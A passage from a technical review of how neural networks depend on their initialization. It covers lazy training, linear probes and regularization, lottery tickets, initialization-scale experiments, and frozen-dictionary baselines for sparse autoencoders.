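A transformer adds each block's output to a running sum, and some recipes multiply that output by $L^{-\alpha}$ for a network of $L$ layers. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, call a layer lazy if the change from updating some of the weights becomes indistinguishable from the linearized change as width and depth grow. For a block that multiplies two weights, the ratio of the curvature term to the linear term is about $L^{\alpha-1}$. At 100 layers this ratio is about a tenth for $\alpha=0.5$ and order one for $\alpha=1$, so only $\alpha=1$ avoids laziness at great depth. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, $\alpha=1$ used 11.8 percent less computation than μP at the best shape, while $\alpha=0.5$ needed about 20 percent more. The theory holds the number of training tokens fixed,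 but those experiments did not.

Lazy training also seems to hurt performance, which is indirect evidence that successful networks are not lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each kind both normally and with its output multiplied by ten million, which makes training lazy. Test accuracy fell from 89.7 to 61.7 percent for one and from 91.0 to 56.7 percent for the other. I would not attribute the whole gap to missing features, because the lazy versions reached only 61 and 55 percent accuracy on their training data.

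 Poor optimization accounts for some of it.

### When the regime changes during training

Several recent analyses treat laziness as a phase that a network can leave. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) counts a network of $m$ units as lazy while no unit has moved further than $1/\sqrt m$ from its start. It proves that, in two-layer networks without a nonlinearity, adding random noise to the training targets moves every unit past that limit with high probability. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) draws on accounts that describe grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalizes only much later, as a delayed move from lazy training to feature learning. A measurement taken halfway through such a run could therefore give the opposite answer to one taken at the end.

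Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study training that starts from an already trained model. They use diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own small product of weights, much like $ab$ above. The network trains to zero squared error on one task, gets fresh output weights, and then trains to zero error on a second task. Many solutions fit the second task, and the initialization determines which one training reaches.

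At one extreme, the network lazily reuses pretrained features, and training minimizes $\sum_d\beta_d^2/|\beta_d^{\text{pre}}|$, where $\beta_d$ is the new coefficient on coordinate $d$ and $\beta_d^{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained one. A coefficient of 1 adds 1 to this sum on a coordinate with pretrained strength 1, and 10 on a coordinate with strength 0.1. At a second extreme, the network ignores the pretrained features and learns a few new ones. At a third, it ignores the pretrained features but is still lazy. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't both rely fully on pretraining and fully prefer few features, though an intermediate regime has some of each.

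Their most relevant result for inheritance concerns the balance between the layers' initial weights. In this model, the balance does not affect which function pretraining learns, but training preserves it, just as it preserved $a^2-b^2$, and it later influences which solution fine-tuning finds. Two pretrained models with identical outputs can therefore fine-tune differently because they were initialized differently. In image classifiers pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved fine-tuning, although the ranking of the scales was not always consistent.

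### What a linear probe keeps

A linear probe is already linear in its weights, so it equals its own linearization however far it moves. That makes it possible to say exactly what it inherits. Leave out the bias, and let the training activations be $h_1,\dots,h_N$ with targets $y_i$. The squared-error loss and its gradient are

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i(w^\top h_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=\sum_i(w^\top h_i-y_i)\,h_i.$$

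The gradient is a weighted sum of training activations, so every gradient step lies in their span, the set of all such sums. The initial vector has a part inside the span and a part $w_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Gradient descent never changes $w_\perp$, whatever the step size or number of steps.

To fit the training activations $(1,0,0)$ with target 1 and $(0,1,0)$ with target −1, a linear probe's first two weights must become 1 and −1, but its third weight can take any value. Two probes that start at $(0,0,2)$ and $(0,0,-2)$ end at $(1,-1,2)$ and $(1,-1,-2)$. Their outputs are identical on the training data, but their cosine is $(1+1-4)/6=-0.33$. On a new activation $(1,0,1)$, the first outputs 3 and the second outputs −1.

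The inherited part matters only if new activations lie partly outside the span of the training activations, but its effect can then be noticeable at ordinary settings. Suppose a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations starts from PyTorch's small random weights. If a new activation vector has entries of about size 1 and a tenth of its squared length lies outside the span, the inherited part typically shifts the probe's output by about 0.18, a sizeable random offset when the targets are 1 and −1.

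The same argument applies to a lazily trained network, with the gradients of its outputs in place of the activations. If a network has a million weights and 10,000 single-number training targets, linearized training can move the weights in at most 10,000 independent directions, so at least 99 percent of the dimensions of weight space keep their initial values.

The simplest way to get rid of $w_\perp$ is to start at zero, which leaves nothing to inherit. Training in the example then ends at $(1,-1,0)$, the shortest vector that fits the data.

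A ridge penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. For any positive $\lambda$, the loss has a single minimum, where $w_\perp$ is zero. Software that solves directly for this minimum returns the same probe every time. The penalty also shrinks the useful weights somewhat. With $\lambda=0.1$, the example's solution is $(0.91,-0.91,0)$.

Gradient descent on the penalized loss shrinks $w_\perp$ gradually. The penalty, equivalent here to weight decay, multiplies $w_\perp$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of it remains after $T$ steps. With $\eta=\lambda=0.01$, that is 90 percent after 1,000 steps and almost nothing after 100,000. Training with weight decay therefore doesn't by itself show that the initialization no longer affects the probe.

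Enough data can also remove the probe's dependence on its initialization. Once the activations span all $d$ dimensions, which takes $d$ linearly independent examples, the initialization has no component perpendicular to the data, and squared error has a unique minimum. Near-duplicate examples contribute little to this span. The exact result holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately and so can take steps outside the span.

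### Noise in directions that barely vary

Regularization has a second purpose, which is easy to confuse with erasing the initialization. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compared ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, with ridge regression on two models. The first was a four-layer toy transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the probe estimated the probability of each state. The second was Llama-2-7B, where the probe estimated a person's birth year from the 4,096 activations at the end of the name, using 8,000 prompts.

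They then tested whether the model uses the probe's direction. For Llama, they copied the component along that direction from one person's activation into another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. They compared this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a random direction and trains it to produce this effect. For the toy model, they made comparable changes to the state probabilities.

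| Model | Method | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

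The least-squares probes were the best at prediction but the worst at steering. On Llama, the error without any intervention is 13.7. Held-out data revealed the problem on Llama, where the least-squares probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 on the training split to 0.38, while ridge's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Held-out data did not reveal it on the toy model, where the least-squares probe still predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than ridge.

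The cause is a division by a small number. Along a principal direction with variance $\sigma_v^2$, the probe's weight is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/N},$$

where cov is the sample covariance between that direction and the target. Chance alone gives an unrelated direction a covariance of about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. For $N=8{,}000$, $\sigma_f=1$ and $\sigma_v=0.001$, least squares turns this into a weight of about 11. The ridge penalty chosen for Llama, $\lambda=10^4$, reduces it to about 0.00001.

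The study is therefore about spurious covariance, not the effects of initialization. Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts for Llama's 4,096 dimensions so that the least-squares solution would be unique. In the toy model, one direction came closer to being unconstrained. It had a variance of $10^{-18}$ but held 91.5 percent of the probe's squared weight. A variance that small may be only rounding error, in which case the data hardly constrain the weight, but the weight still did not come from a random initialization.

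On the Llama data, a probe trained by gradient descent would keep its initial weights longest along the directions with the least variance. The largest variance along any direction was 25,570, and gradient descent on the average squared error becomes unstable if the step size exceeds 2 divided by that number. At the largest stable step size, the error along a direction with variance 0.02 would take about 640,000 steps to fall to 37 percent of its initial value. With the ridge penalty that Emneby and colleagues selected, it would take about 10,000. Low-variance directions are therefore risky for both kinds of probe, because a direct solver adds amplified noise to the weights along them and a short run of gradient descent leaves those weights near their initial values.

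Even a tiny penalty removes $w_\perp$ if one solves for the minimum, but it does little to reduce the noise. To control the noise, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work. Their evidence on language models comes from one model and one property, and they note that most probes used in practice are logistic, which their theory doesn't cover.

### Logistic probes

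The logistic loss also depends on the weights only through $w^\top h_i$, so plain gradient descent leaves $w_\perp$ unchanged here too. If some direction separates the two classes perfectly, which is common when there are more dimensions than examples, increasing the weights along that direction always lowers the loss. The loss then has no finite minimum, and the rest of the weight vector grows without limit. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that the weights approach the max-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary.

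A fixed $w_\perp$ then makes up a shrinking share of the weight vector, but the vector grows only logarithmically. In the three-dimensional example, with the targets as class labels, the first weight $u$ satisfies $u+e^u=t+1$, where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. The cosine between the two probes with third weights of 2 and −2 is 0.41 at $t=10$, 0.92 at $t=1{,}000$ and 0.98 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. Under squared error it would have stayed at −0.33. Their raw scores on an activation $(0,0,1)$ differ by 4 throughout, so two logistic probes can point in nearly the same direction and still give different scores to inputs unlike their training data. A ridge penalty restores a single finite minimum, as it does for squared error.

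### Laziness has to be measured

The theorems on networks describe limits, but a real model has finite width, finite depth and a particular training recipe. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied a richness setting in an image classifier of width 4,096 and measured the change in its features as one minus CKA. The change showed a transition at a certain value of the setting rather than growing in proportion to it. Locating that transition took an experiment; knowing the architecture and initialization would not have been enough, because the loss, learning rate, noise in the targets and length of training can all shift a network between the lazy and rich regimes.

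A small change in the weights doesn't prove that training was lazy, because a concentrated 10 percent change can give a matrix a new strongest direction. A direct test is to train the linearized model alongside the real one and compare their outputs. Chizat and colleagues used a check that needs less compute. They measured the share of ReLU units that fire on the same inputs after training as before, and took values near 100 percent as a strong sign of effective linearization.

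Pretrained models may differ from random ones in this respect. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that language models are nearly linearized during fine-tuning, even though pretraining clearly teaches them features. None of these theorems covers a TopK SAE with fixed-length decoder vectors trained with Adam, so only experiments can test the suggestion that SAEs train lazily.

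## Experiments that change a network's initial weights

The most direct test of dependence on initialization is to change a network's initial weights, retrain it and compare the results. Researchers have varied both the random values of these weights and their overall size.

### Winning tickets

Engineers have long known that they can delete most of a trained network's weights, often 90 percent, with little loss of accuracy. But a network that small usually learned slowly and ended up less accurate if they trained it from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the small network needed the initial values it had had inside the large one. They tested this in four steps:

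1. Draw random initial weights $\theta_0$ and train the whole network.
2. Delete the weights that are smallest in absolute value after training. A mask $m$ records the choice, with a 1 for each surviving weight and a 0 for each deleted one.
3. Reset every surviving weight to its value in $\theta_0$.
4. Train this smaller network, $m\odot\theta_0$, by itself.

Frankle and Carbin deleted about 20 percent of the remaining weights per round, each time resetting the surviving weights to their initial values and retraining. After fifteen rounds, $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5 percent, of the weights remain. This method produced smaller networks than deleting the weights in a single round. They called the resulting network a winning ticket if it matched the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Their control kept the same mask but drew new random initial values for the surviving weights, so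 only those values differed.

On LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, the initial values mattered. With 21 percent of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control became less accurate than the full network at about that size, but the ticket did not until only 2.9 percent of the weights remained. In three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full network and were more than three percentage points more accurate. But with moderate pruning, the control also improved on the full network in two of the three, so a good mask can help even without the original values.

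Frankle and Carbin repeated the experiment from five different initializations and consistently found tickets, so it doesn't really show that some random draws are lucky, as the lottery metaphor suggests. The control breaks the match between a mask and the initial values that produced it, and a new draw would presumably have its own ticket under a different mask. The result also doesn't imply that the full network's accuracy depends on the draw. In later experiments on the same network, accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points across three initializations.

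Frankle and Carbin found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did. The tickets' initial weights were therefore not already close to their trained values, even though the pruned network depended on them.

### Learning rates and larger networks

Liu, Sun and colleagues soon challenged this result in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), reporting that, at the best learning rate, the winning-ticket values gave no improvement over new random ones. They also questioned whether pruned networks benefit from keeping their *trained* weights. When they deleted whole channels from a ResNet-34 image classifier, further training from the surviving trained weights gave 72.56 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Training the same small network from random weights gave 72.77 percent with the original number of passes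 through the data, and 73.03 percent with more. When they deleted individual weights instead, training from random weights did about as well on smaller datasets but worse on ImageNet.

Frankle and Carbin had seen the same sensitivity to the learning rate. On VGG-19, a network of 20 million weights, they found no tickets at the standard rate of 0.1. With warmup, which raised the rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, they found tickets again, even after removing 98.5 percent of the weights. They replied that Liu and colleagues had pruned at most 80 percent of VGG-19's weights, and that the initial values matter only beyond that point.

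Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) compared both controls in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three initializations.

| Network and learning rate | Weights kept | Full network | Original values | Same mask, new values | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, 0.1 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
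| ResNet-20, 0.01 | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 | 85.7 |
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| VGG-16, 0.1 with warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |

For ResNet-20, using the original values raises accuracy by more than four points at the low learning rate but gives no gain at the standard one. The low rate also lowers the full network's accuracy by three points, so this ticket matches a mediocre network. The VGG-16 result with warmup is stronger evidence, because the ticket comes within half a point of the best full network in the table and the original values still add 2.5 points. On ImageNet, a pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.7 percent with the original values and 73.4 percent with new ones, compared with about 76 percent for the full network.

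### One start, two data orders

Frankle and colleagues found a pattern in these successes and failures by asking how much the start determines in the first place. They made two copies of a network with identical initial weights and trained each on the same images in a different random order, with different random crops and flips. Then they moved in a straight line from one set of trained weights, $W_1$, to the other, $W_2$, and measured the test error $\mathcal E$ along the way:

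$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E(W_1)+\mathcal E(W_2)\big).$$

If the barrier is near zero, the two copies are linearly mode connected, which means they lie in the same connected low-error region. Frankle and colleagues counted barriers under 2 percentage points as near zero and called a network stable if its copies met this threshold.

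LeNet was stable from initialization, but none of the larger networks was. When the weights of two trained copies of a larger network were averaged, the error rose to the level of random guessing. Changing the order of the data was enough to change which region training reached, so the initial weights alone did not determine it.

They then trained a single network for a while before copying it. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps (3 percent of its training) and ResNet-50 after 18 passes through the data (20 percent). The copies' shorter training after the split did not explain this, because ResNet-20 and VGG-16 gave the same result when each copy got a full-length run. For these networks, an early checkpoint determines the outcome in a way that the random initialization does not.

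Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, because the barrier depends on their locations in weight space. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$. Swapping the two units doesn't change the function, but halfway between the old and new versions all the weights are zero, and so is the output. A barrier between trained copies therefore doesn't prove that they learned different things, though the absence of one is good evidence that they ended up in the same place.

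The pruned networks followed the same pattern. At these extreme sparsities, they matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable. This suggested a change to step 3 of the ticket procedure, called rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from an early checkpoint rather than from initialization. Rewinding to step 500 of 63,000 was enough for ResNet-20, as was rewinding to the fifth pass through the data for ResNet-50. Keeping the same mask but giving the surviving weights new random values did not work.

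Rewinding extended the ticket result to ImageNet. But a weight at step 500 already reflects tens of thousands of training images, so comparing it with new random values no longer isolates the effect of the random draw. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling these subnetworks winning tickets. The clean evidence that the draw itself matters comes from experiments with small networks, low learning rates and warmup, all after heavy pruning.

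### Masks on untrained weights

A mask can also replace weight training. Zhou and colleagues (2019) found that deleting the right weights from an untrained network raises its accuracy far above chance. Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) developed this into edge-popup, which assigns each weight a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. It improves the scores by gradient descent but never changes the weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts that the method found a subnetwork of a randomly initialized Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

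The search for the mask used labelled images and gradient descent, so it was effectively training, and the result is weaker evidence than it appears that a random start is sufficient. The search also had a lot of freedom, because masking a million weights involves a million keep-or-delete decisions, each of which can depend on the data.

Choosing which random numbers to add can produce a desired sum without changing any of the numbers. Twenty numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million, and most of the subsets' sums fall within a range a few units wide. There is therefore usually a subset whose sum matches a chosen target near the middle of that range to about five decimal places. Another 20 random numbers would work as well, with a different choice of subset. The same idea helps explain proofs that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork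 approximating any given target network.

A learned mask on random weights shows that a function can be built by selecting among random values. It doesn't show that someone could have found the function in the untrained network, or that those particular values were needed. To attribute the function to the random values alone, one would have to choose the mask at random too.

### Signs

If a ticket needs its original values, it may need only part of each one. A weight's initial value consists of a sign and a magnitude, and Zhou and colleagues reported that restoring the signs mattered more than restoring the magnitudes. A later experiment by Frankle and others seemed to contradict this, because applying a pruned network's signs to the original initial magnitudes worked less well than using the network's signs and magnitudes together.

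In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) traced the failure to the normalization layers, which rescale and shift activations. A rescaling weight starts at 1 and almost always stays positive, so its sign carries no information. A shift starts at 0, so giving it a sign doesn't change it. When Oh and colleagues kept the trained normalization values and drew new magnitudes for everything else, the network trained about as well as the original pruned one.

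They then removed the need for trained normalization values. While training and pruning the source network, they mixed its normalization values with their initial ones in random proportions at every step, so that the network would also work with untrained normalization. They then applied only the mask and the signs to a new random initialization and trained as usual. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 27 percent of its weights reached 74.65 percent accuracy this way. The source network, which kept its trained values, reached 74.48 percent after the same final training, and an unpruned network reached 75.26 percent. Signs and a mask from ordinary pruning gave only 73.20 percent. The method also worked for MLP-Mixer, a different kind of image classifier. With 11 percent of its weights, it reached 58.62 percent from new magnitudes and 58.77 percent from trained ones.

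The random magnitudes seem to matter very little once the mask and signs are right. But the signs came from a trained network, and the experiment doesn't separate those that training may have flipped from those that may be unchanged since initialization. It shows that a mask and signs can transfer what a network learned to a new random initialization, but not that a network inherits its solution from its initial signs.

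Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, study what a lottery ticket preserves. They use a toy task built from logical clauses, where they can identify the network's code for each feature and measure distances between codes. In the winning tickets, the initial weights already put the features near their final codes, in positions that interfere little with one another. Measurements based on these distances often found tickets better than standard weight-based methods did.

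This can be true even though Frankle and Carbin observed that ticket weights move further than others, because they measured distance between individual weights rather than between codes. Many weights can grow a lot without changing which units represent a feature. If the toy result holds in larger networks, a cosine between initial and trained weights could miss the kind of closeness that matters most to interpretability researchers. So far, the only evidence for this comes from the toy task.

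### Changing the initial scale

Lottery ticket experiments replace a network's initial weights with another random draw of the same typical size. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varies that size. Each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_w^2/n_{\text{in}}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the unit and $\sigma_w=1$ is a common default. The paper defines initialization memory as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across values of $\sigma_w$, with the rest of the training recipe held fixed.

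Their main experiment trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer network with 6.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10. It covered 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, or 6,250 runs. Every run lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training data), with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and decayed. The optimizers were:

- SGD, which is gradient descent on small random batches of data;
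- SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next;
- Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients;
- AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay;
- Muon, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole.

At a batch size of 128, plain SGD reached 85.0 percent test accuracy from $\sigma_w=0.1$ but only 58.6 percent from $\sigma_w=2.5$. Accuracy had already fallen to 67.5 percent at the default scale of 1. Average training accuracy exceeded 99.5 percent at every scale, so the difference wasn't visible in how well the networks fit their training data. The gap was only 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Weight decay can't explain these smaller gaps, because Adam had none. At a batch size of 16, the gap was 22.8 points for plain SGD, 10.9 for SGD with momentum and 1.6 for Adam.

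The overall length of the weight vector showed the same contrast. Networks that started with larger weights ended with larger weights under SGD, while networks with different starting lengths moved toward a common length under the other three optimizers.

More training did not help SGD. After 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, the gap was still about 26 points at batch size 128 and 21.9 at batch size 16, though this check used one seed and five scales. Once a network fits its training data, its gradients are tiny, so further epochs hardly change its weights.

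Changing the training recipe did narrow the gap. At batch size 128, raising the initial learning rate to 0.01 reduced it only to 23.8 points, but combining that rate with a ridge ($L_2$) penalty of 0.01 reduced it to 0.3. Random crops and flips of the training images reduced the original gap from 26.5 to 18.9. Das and colleagues also tried a standard tuned recipe for such networks: a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a small weight penalty, and crops and flips. At batch size 128 it reached 94.2 percent from both $\sigma_w=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=2.5$, the two extremes and the only scales they tested with it. At batch size 16 the same recipe was unstable, and some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch.

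In deeper networks, part of the gap arises because a large initialization prevents the network from fitting its training data well, not because the solution it finds generalizes badly. With SGD at batch size 128, the gap for ResNet-56 was 24.2 points, but the network initialized with $\sigma_w=2.5$ reached only 61 percent accuracy on its training data.

Even in ResNet-9, the gap may reflect less inherited content than the term "memory" suggests. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard size. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c$ therefore leaves the function almost unchanged, as Das and colleagues note, but it divides the gradient by $c$. Because the weights are $c$ times as large and each SGD step is $c$ times as small, the *relative* change per step falls by a factor of $c^2$. Going from $\sigma_w=0.1$ to $2.5$ makes $c=25$, which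 reduces SGD's relative steps by a factor of 625. Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so its relative steps shrink only about 25-fold. Much of SGD's gap could thus come from an extremely low effective learning rate at large scales. That would still be dependence on the initialization, but through the speed of training rather than any pattern in the random weights.

The study also provides little evidence about the effect of the particular random draw, because it averages accuracy over ten seeds at each scale, and each seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Ten networks could all reach 94.2 percent accuracy with quite different internal representations, and the gap would still be zero.

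### Three clocks

Das and colleagues explain the pattern by counting accumulated effects rather than epochs. Their starting point is a model with two weights $a$ and $b$ and the loss $(ab-1)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves the imbalance $D=a^2-b^2$, as in the earlier two-weight example. A run that starts at $a=1$, $b=6$ has $D=-35$. When it reaches $ab=1$, it satisfies

$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{D^2+4}\approx35.1,$$

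whereas the smallest solution, $a=b=1$, has $a^2+b^2=2$. The model has fit its target perfectly, but its weights are still large because they started large.

Several things can erase this imbalance. A penalty that shrinks both weights at rate $\lambda$ multiplies $D$ by $e^{-2\lambda t}$ after training time $t$. Finite steps have a weaker effect. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, one step of size $\eta$ gives

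$$D_{\text{new}}=D\,(1-\eta^2g^2).$$

When training uses the full dataset, $g$ vanishes at the solution and the shrinking stops. With small batches, $g$ keeps fluctuating with a variance inversely proportional to the batch size, so the shrinking continues. Adam multiplies the steps for the two weights by different factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which changes $D$ by about $-2\eta\,g\,ab\,(\alpha-\beta)$. This change is proportional to $\eta$, while the shrinking is proportional to $\eta^2$, so for small steps the change from Adam can be much larger.

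Adding up each effect over all training steps $k$ gives three clocks:

$$\mathcal T_{\text{SGD}}=\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2,\qquad \mathcal T_{L_2}=\lambda\sum_k\eta_k,\qquad \mathcal T_{\text{adapt}}=\sum_k\eta_k.$$

The accuracy gaps in their sweep provide a check on the SGD clock. The table covers SGD without momentum or a weight penalty, and does not account for learning-rate decay. Most of the rows with higher learning rates or longer training are based on a single seed.

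| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | SGD clock | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 469 | 4.5 |

The clock orders these runs well. It depends on the square of the learning rate, so raising the rate tenfold advances it as much as training for a hundred times longer. This explains why 5,000 epochs at a low rate achieved less than 300 at a higher one. The learning rate in the last row also reduced accuracy for the run starting from the smallest scale, to 80.3 percent from 87.6 percent at a rate of 0.01, so that row is less impressive than it looks.

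The $L_2$ clock also tracks the gap well. At batch size 128, a learning rate of 0.001 with a penalty of 0.01 gives a clock of 0.94 and a gap of 18.5 points. A learning rate of 0.01 with a penalty of 0.001 gives the same clock and a gap of 17.4 points. Keeping the learning rate at 0.01 and raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.005 increases the clock to 4.7 and shrinks the gap to 0.9 points.

But the numbers don't follow the two-weight model closely. At a clock of 0.94, even after allowing for the decaying learning rate, the model predicts that about 39 percent of the imbalance remains. The accuracy gap had fallen only from 23.8 to 17.4 points, so 73 percent of it remained. The clocks also have no common unit, so Adam's reading of about 94 after 300 epochs at batch size 128 doesn't mean that it erased the initial scale 100,000 times as fast as SGD. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a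 way to organize the experiments, not as a theorem about real networks.

Adam doesn't guarantee that training removes the initialization's influence either. In the two-weight model trained on the full data, Adam moved $D$ from −35 to about −27 and then stalled because the gradient had vanished. When Adam used small batches instead, $D$ went to about zero.

A decoder vector of fixed length can inherit only its direction from initialization, and Das and colleagues did not vary direction separately from the rest of the seed. So although researchers usually train SAEs with Adam on small batches, this is only limited evidence that SAEs also lose the influence of their initialization.

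## Experiments that hold a dictionary near its random start

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries frozen at their random initial values or kept close to them, and compared these with ordinary SAEs. If a dictionary of random directions scores as well as a trained one, a good score is not evidence that training found meaningful directions.

### Three ways to freeze an SAE

They built three frozen baselines:

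- In the frozen decoder, every decoder vector keeps its random initial value. Training changes only the encoder and the biases.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder vectors keep their random values. Training can change the decoder and the threshold above which each latent fires.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, decoder vectors can move, but a projection keeps each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start. The encoder is free.

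Each version was trained on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B (32 layers). The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The random vectors were either spread evenly over all directions or drawn with the covariance of real activations, and the main comparison uses whichever start worked better for each baseline. The frozen decoder worked better with the covariance start, so its random vectors in that comparison still contain some information about the data.

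Besides explained variance, the experiments used three kinds of score. For auto-interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most. A second copy uses the description to judge which of 100 texts activate the latent. Half do, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing picks the one latent (top-1) or five latents (top-5) that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, and trains a probe on them. Guessing again scores 0.5. Causal editing copies the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second.

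These results are for layer 12 of Gemma. The SAEs average 160 active latents per token and are BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens.

| Version | Explained variance | Auto-interpretability | Top-1 probing | Top-5 probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
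| Frozen decoder, covariance start | 0.570 | high (plotted) | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, even start | 0.430 | – | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, even start | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three measures.

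### How close the ties are

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the fully trained SAE was significantly better than each of five frozen variants. They did this for two SAE types at three layers, which makes 30 comparisons per score. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for top-1 probing and 20 for causal editing. They describe roughly a quarter of the downstream comparisons (probing and editing) as not significant, but 19 of 60 is closer to a third.

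The soft-frozen decoder accounts for many of those 19. It was never significantly worse at causal editing and was significantly worse at top-1 probing in only two of six comparisons. The fully frozen variants were significantly worse in 39 of their 48 downstream comparisons.

The remaining ties don't establish equality, because each test used only three seeds. The probing scores of the trained and soft-frozen SAEs typically had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across seeds, so a gap has to exceed about 0.05 to be significant. Several of the gaps are smaller than that.

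Causal editing is also a poor test at two of the three layers. On Llama, one frozen decoder collapsed, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500. It still scored 0.485 at causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the first fact but preserves the second. At layer 19 of Gemma, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51. The score could separate good dictionaries from useless ones only at layer 12, where it did separate the fully frozen baselines from the trained SAE.

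The causal-editing test also trains a mask to choose which latents to copy. As with the learned masks on untrained networks, training this mask uses data to search over random parts, so some of a frozen dictionary's success may come from the search.

### What random directions reconstruct

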